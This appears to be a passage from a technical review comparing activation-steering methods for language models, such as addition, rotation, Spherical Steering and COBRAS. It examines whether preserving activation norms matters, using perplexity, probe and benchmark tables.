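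The rotation comes right after a normalization, so it changes the copy that the sublayer reads but not the residual stream itself. Vu and Nguyen therefore repeat it before every attention and MLP sublayer. In their tests at 10-degree intervals around the circle, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters produced coherent text at every angle. The two 3-billion-parameter models often didn't, and one of them had raised perplexity over more than half of the circle. An adaptive version, which rotates only activations that already point partly along b₁, kept perplexity lower and steadier.

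The formula above, as published, preserves the norm of h. For example, suppose p has coordinates (3, 4) and the rest of h has length 12, so h has length 13. Steering to θ = 0 moves p to (5, 0), and h still has length 13. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, say the formula doesn't preserve the norm, and they blame the collapse of small models partly on this. An error in length would matter here, because there is no normalization between the rotation and the sublayer. But Dang and Ngo assume that nothing should change when θ = 0, which would be true only if θ were the amount of rotation. In this formula, θ is the angle p is rotated to.

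Their own method rotates by θ, and only at layers where the two sets of contrasting examples fall on opposite sides of zero along b₁. In eight models, its perplexity didn't pass their threshold for instability at any angle, while both versions of Angular Steering often passed it, especially in small models. The improvement could come from steering fewer layers or from the different kind of rotation, so it isn't evidence about length.

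### Rotation toward the steering vector

You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, rotate each activation straight toward v, in the plane that contains both, and keep its length. If θ is the angle between h and v, they cover a fraction t of it. With v and ĥ (the direction of h) both of length 1,

new h = (length of h) × [sin((1 − t)θ) × ĥ + sin(tθ) × v] / sin θ

At t = 0.3, an activation that starts 100 degrees from v ends up 70 degrees from it, and one that starts at 60 degrees ends up at 42.

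A gate sets t for each token based on the token's concept score, so that the method mostly steers activations that point away from v. The gate can be nearly on or off. With the settings in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026), t is zero for concept scores above about 0.01 and reaches 97 percent of its maximum at a score of −0.1.

You et al. justify keeping the activation norm fixed by comparing true and false answers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The average norms of the two groups differed by less than 1 percent at every layer. This suggests the norm doesn't encode truthfulness, but it doesn't show that changing the norm is harmful.

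### Six methods on seven models

Aparin and Gaintseva tested this assumption with six methods, which differ in whether they keep the norm and whether they give every token the same concept score. In the table, v has length 1, γ is the target score, and n is the direction of the part of h perpendicular to v.

| Method | Steered activation | Norm | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | h + αv | Changes | Varies by token |
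| Renormalized addition | h + αv, rescaled to the length of h | Kept | Varies by token |
| Fixed-angle rotation | h turned toward v by a set angle | Kept | Varies by token |
| Matched addition | h + αv, with α chosen for each token | Changes | γ |
| Set-score rotation | (length of h) × (γv + √(1 − γ²) n) | Kept | γ |
| Scaled rotation | Set-score rotation times a constant | Scaled | γ |

Set-score rotation is a variant of Spherical Steering that rotates every token to the same score. The original method, from You and colleagues, rotates each token by a fraction of its remaining angle.

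For each of the seven models, which had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, Aparin and Gaintseva built difference-of-means vectors for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment (from two datasets). They steered every token at 75 percent of the model's depth. They tuned the methods that had no set score so that their average score matched the target. To measure damage, they computed perplexity relative to the unsteered model on Wikipedia passages, and accuracy on 300 MMLU questions. Because the passages are fixed, a steered model can't lower its perplexity by repeating itself.

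The first experiment used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to recognize each concept from the activations. For every model and dataset, probes trained on normalized activations had an accuracy within 1 percentage point of probes trained on the raw ones. Probes given only the norm were between 45 and 58 percent accurate, while guessing would give about 50 percent.

| Model and dataset | Raw activation | Normalized activation | Norm alone |
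|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, truthfulness | 81.6% | 81.1% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sentiment (SST-2) | 92.5% | 92.4% | 53.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, sentiment (SST-2) | 71.6% | 71.0% | 48.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, toxicity | 83.9% | 84.5% | 47.1% |

The norm-only result is better evidence than the match between the first two columns, especially in Gemma, where norms vary a lot between prompts and still don't predict the concept. The match is partly expected, because a linear probe decides by the sign of w·h plus a constant, and dividing h by its length can't change the sign of w·h. Only the constant can make the two probes disagree, and it has little effect when activations have similar norms.

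A probe also shows what a classifier can read from an activation, not how the model uses it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* found that probing and steering work best with different directions, and this also held for gated rotation wherever the comparison was possible.

### When the norm matters

Plain and renormalized addition behaved alike. Fixed-angle rotation keeps the norm, as renormalized addition does, but its perplexity was much higher at high scores. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this to how each method spreads the turning across tokens. The first token may matter most. Its activation is very long, so adding a fixed αv hardly turns it, while a fixed-angle rotation turns it fully and could disrupt the attention sink.

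These comparisons cast doubt on whether norm preservation explains a result from You and colleagues. They measured how many directions a set of activations effectively spreads over, a number that falls as steering makes the activations more alike. When that number had fallen by about 50, multiple-choice accuracy was 8 to 10 points higher with rotation than with addition. But rotation and addition also turn the activations of individual tokens by different amounts, which could produce the gain even if preserving the norm had no effect.

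*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) likewise reports that rotating the activation worked better than a matched additive update, which adds a vector perpendicular to the activation. If the two updates had the same step length, they turned the activation by different angles. A perpendicular step as long as the activation turns it by 45 degrees, while rotating it along an arc of that length turns it by about 57 degrees.

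Length did matter once every token had the same concept score. At high scores, set-score rotation had much higher perplexity and lower MMLU accuracy than matched addition, even though both give the same direction. Aparin and Gaintseva then varied the length alone. The middle columns show perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's, averaged over models and datasets. The last column shows the change in task gain, in percentage points, from the original norm to 1.2 times that norm.

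| Target score | Norm × 0.9 | Norm kept | Norm × 1.1 | Norm × 1.2 | Task gain, kept → × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.6 → 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 6.0 → 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 6.7 → 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 263 | 152 | 107 | 84 | 3.5 → 4.8 |

At a score of 0.7, the longer norm cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and had the lowest perplexity in all 70 runs. But the model's perplexity was still 84 times normal, which makes it useless, and the task result changed by little more than a point, a smaller gain than at 0.5. At scores where someone might steer, the benefit ranges from almost nothing at 0.3 to about a fifth at 0.5.

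### What a longer activation can change

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation's norm limits how much information it can hold. If so, adding a strong concept while keeping the norm fixed displaces information needed for fluent text, whereas an activation with a larger norm can hold both.

This explanation conflicts with normalization, which gives the next sublayer the same input whatever the activation's length. Making the activation 1.2 times as long also doesn't change the relative sizes of the part along the concept direction and the rest of the activation. At a score of 0.7, these two parts are about equally long, whatever the activation's total length.

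Length matters only once later sublayers add their outputs to the stream. If y is the steered activation,

1.2y + later outputs = 1.2 × (y + later outputs / 1.2)

In a model that normalizes each sublayer's input, making all the steered activations 1.2 times as long is equivalent to keeping their norm and shrinking every later sublayer's output by 17 percent, because every later normalization removes the common factor of 1.2. Scaling the activations just before the final normalization would have no effect, since no sublayer outputs remain to be added.

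So the result in the table means that a strongly steered model predicts text better when the last quarter of its layers contributes less. This makes sense if steering has changed those layers' inputs so much that their outputs make the predictions worse. With weak steering, their outputs are still useful, so shrinking them should make predictions slightly worse. Perplexity did rise at a score of 0.1, from 1.10 to 1.12 times the unsteered level.

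One version of the "more room" idea holds, because set-score rotation shrinks the original content in the residual stream to make room for the concept, while addition leaves that content at full length. For an activation that starts perpendicular to v, a score of 0.5 leaves 87 percent of the original length and a score of 0.7 leaves 71 percent. Multiplying the norm by 1.2 raises these figures to 104 and 86 percent. The original content is then larger relative to the outputs of later layers, but not relative to the concept.

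At a score of 0.7, matched addition makes an initially perpendicular activation 1.4 times as long, which is more than the largest factor in the sweep. The best factor for set-score rotation could therefore be higher than 1.2.

It is less clear why renormalizing plain addition made so little difference, since the same arithmetic applies. The later outputs may have been less harmful there, because plain addition turns the longest activations least. In the sweep, length has almost no effect until perplexity has risen several-fold.

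### What happens to the rest of the activation

Steering can do different amounts of damage even when the norm and the concept score stay the same. Aparin and Gaintseva held both fixed and turned n, the rest of the activation, toward other directions. Perplexity rose by about 5 percent with a turn of 0.1 radians (6 degrees) and by about 22 percent with a turn of 0.2 radians. Turning n toward directions in which activations vary most did the most harm. At 0.2 radians, this raised perplexity by 32 to 43 percent, compared with 15 to 21 percent for random directions, though they tested only two directions of each of these kinds.

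This is a problem for the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a push of a given length as less unusual along an axis where activations vary a lot. Activations may vary along such an axis because it carries information that later layers use, in which case disturbing it would do more harm. Of two pushes, the one that leaves activations closer to ordinary can evidently destroy more information from the prompt.

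Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, build a method around that loss of information. They fix the norm and the concept score, then look for the steered activation x that minimizes

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

The matrix Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text, so the method penalizes changes more along directions where activations are usually large. If the penalty is the same in every direction, the solution is a rotation straight toward v. Otherwise, the method starts from that rotation and changes the activation in small steps while keeping the required score.

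In Qwen2.5-14B, this cost had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks. But the points came from different steering strengths, and stronger steering raises almost any measure of change while lowering accuracy. A fairer test is whether minimizing the cost helps at equal strength, and there the gains over straight rotation were small:

| Model | Perplexity, straight rotation | Perplexity, least damage | Accuracy, straight rotation | Accuracy, least damage |
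|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.60 | 6.53 | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5.67 | 5.56 | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 2.81 | 2.80 | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2.15 | 2.15 | 71.9% | 72.2% |

These results are averages over strengths from 0 to 180 degrees, so they could hide a larger gain at some strengths. They agree with Aparin and Gaintseva's test, in which perplexity was lowest on the straight path in almost every case. Keeping the direction of the rest of the activation unchanged seems close to the best option.

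### Strength set for each token or prompt

Choosing the strength separately for each input may matter more than choosing between addition and rotation. Vu and Nguyen use the simplest rule, which either rotates an activation or leaves it unchanged. You et al. instead use a gate that adjusts the fraction of the angle applied. In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B, ungated rotation sharply damaged open-ended answers once the strength passed 0.6, while gated rotation stayed stable up to 1.0.

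Some methods also let the steering direction depend on the activation. *Steering Geometry* (2026) describes one such method, ODESteer, which moves an activation along a learned flow. The steering strength is how long the activation moves along that flow.

Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, combine both kinds of adjustment in a method called COBRAS. "Riemannian" refers to the geometry of curved surfaces, here the sphere of activations with a given norm. At each of several short steps, COBRAS computes an average direction toward nearby examples of the desired behavior and away from nearby examples of the undesired one. The distance it moves along the sphere is the product of four numbers:

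- an overall strength that the experimenter chooses
- the token's initial angle from the difference-of-means direction
- a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the token's concept score rises
- a factor between 0 and 1 for the whole prompt, which shrinks when the prompt's activation is unlike the examples used to build the method

The table gives perplexity in their detoxification test.

| Model | Unsteered | Plain addition | Spherical Steering | COBRAS |
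|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 15.4 | 75.6 | 21.5 | 15.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.5 | 18.9 | 21.3 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.6 | 19.6 | 23.0 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2 | 28.2 | 68.5 | 23.8 |

Spherical Steering and COBRAS both preserve the norm, but in Qwen one tripled perplexity and the other barely changed it. Plain addition, which changes the norm, gave much higher perplexity than Spherical Steering in Falcon but lower perplexity in the other three models. The methods reduced toxicity by different amounts, and addition reduced it the most in Falcon, so the table doesn't compare their perplexity at equal toxicity reduction. It does show that preserving the norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for fluent text.

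Dalili and colleagues also tested a simpler prompt-level gate on four methods, including plain addition and Spherical Steering. The methods used vectors for truthfulness, and the gate reduced steering on prompts unlike the truthfulness examples. With the gate, all four methods stayed close to the unsteered accuracy on MMLU and grade-school mathematics. The gate also lowered their scores on the truthfulness test by 1.8 to 4.5 points. It protects performance on unrelated tasks by hardly steering the model on them, so it doesn't reduce the damage on prompts that the methods do steer.

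### Whether an angle gives a straighter response

An angle is a more natural scale for strength than α because normalization keeps only direction. In the earlier example, steering happens just before the final normalization, v is perpendicular to h, the unsteered log-odds are −4.6, and v alone gives log-odds of 3.

| Angle turned | Relative strength needed | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
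| 0° | 0 | −4.6 | 1% |
| 15° | 0.27 | −3.7 | 2% |
| 30° | 0.58 | −2.5 | 8% |
| 45° | 1 | −1.1 | 24% |
| 60° | 1.7 | 0.3 | 57% |
| 75° | 3.7 | 1.7 | 85% |
| 90° | No limit | 3.0 | 95% |

Each 15 degrees adds between 0.9 and 1.4 to the log-odds, so the log-odds rise almost linearly with the angle. They would flatten out if α increased in equal steps. The concept score is a worse scale than the angle in this example, since four equal steps in the score from 0 to 1 add 0.9, 1.2, 1.7 and 3.8 to the log-odds.

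The line isn't exactly straight, because the log-odds follow part of a sine wave as the angle changes, and the softmax still converts them to probabilities along an S-curve.

Rotation produces much the same curves as addition. You et al. swept the strength of Spherical Steering, which has a maximum of 1.0, at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B. The method rotates a given activation by an angle proportional to this strength.

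| Strength | Answers judged truthful | Answers judged informative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 96% |
| 0.4 | 49% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 92% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 72% |
| 0.7 | 86% | 43% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 17% |
| 1.0 | 97% | 12% |

The truthful share rose 11 points over the first 0.4, 37 over the next 0.3 and 11 over the last 0.3. Judging by the last column, part of the rise may come from answers that avoid false statements by saying very little.

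Differences between tokens also don't explain why the effect isn't proportional to steering strength. When Aparin and Gaintseva gave every token the same concept score and kept the norm, the average task gain still leveled off between scores of 0.3 and 0.5 and then declined.

Expressing steering strength as an angle also can't remove a plateau that later layers create. Heimersheim and Mendel measured in degrees of rotation and still found a flat stretch near the start of GPT-2. Measuring the log-odds of prepared answers at evenly spaced angles, one prompt at a time, would show how much of the curvature remains without the effects of the softmax and the shrinking rotation per unit of α.
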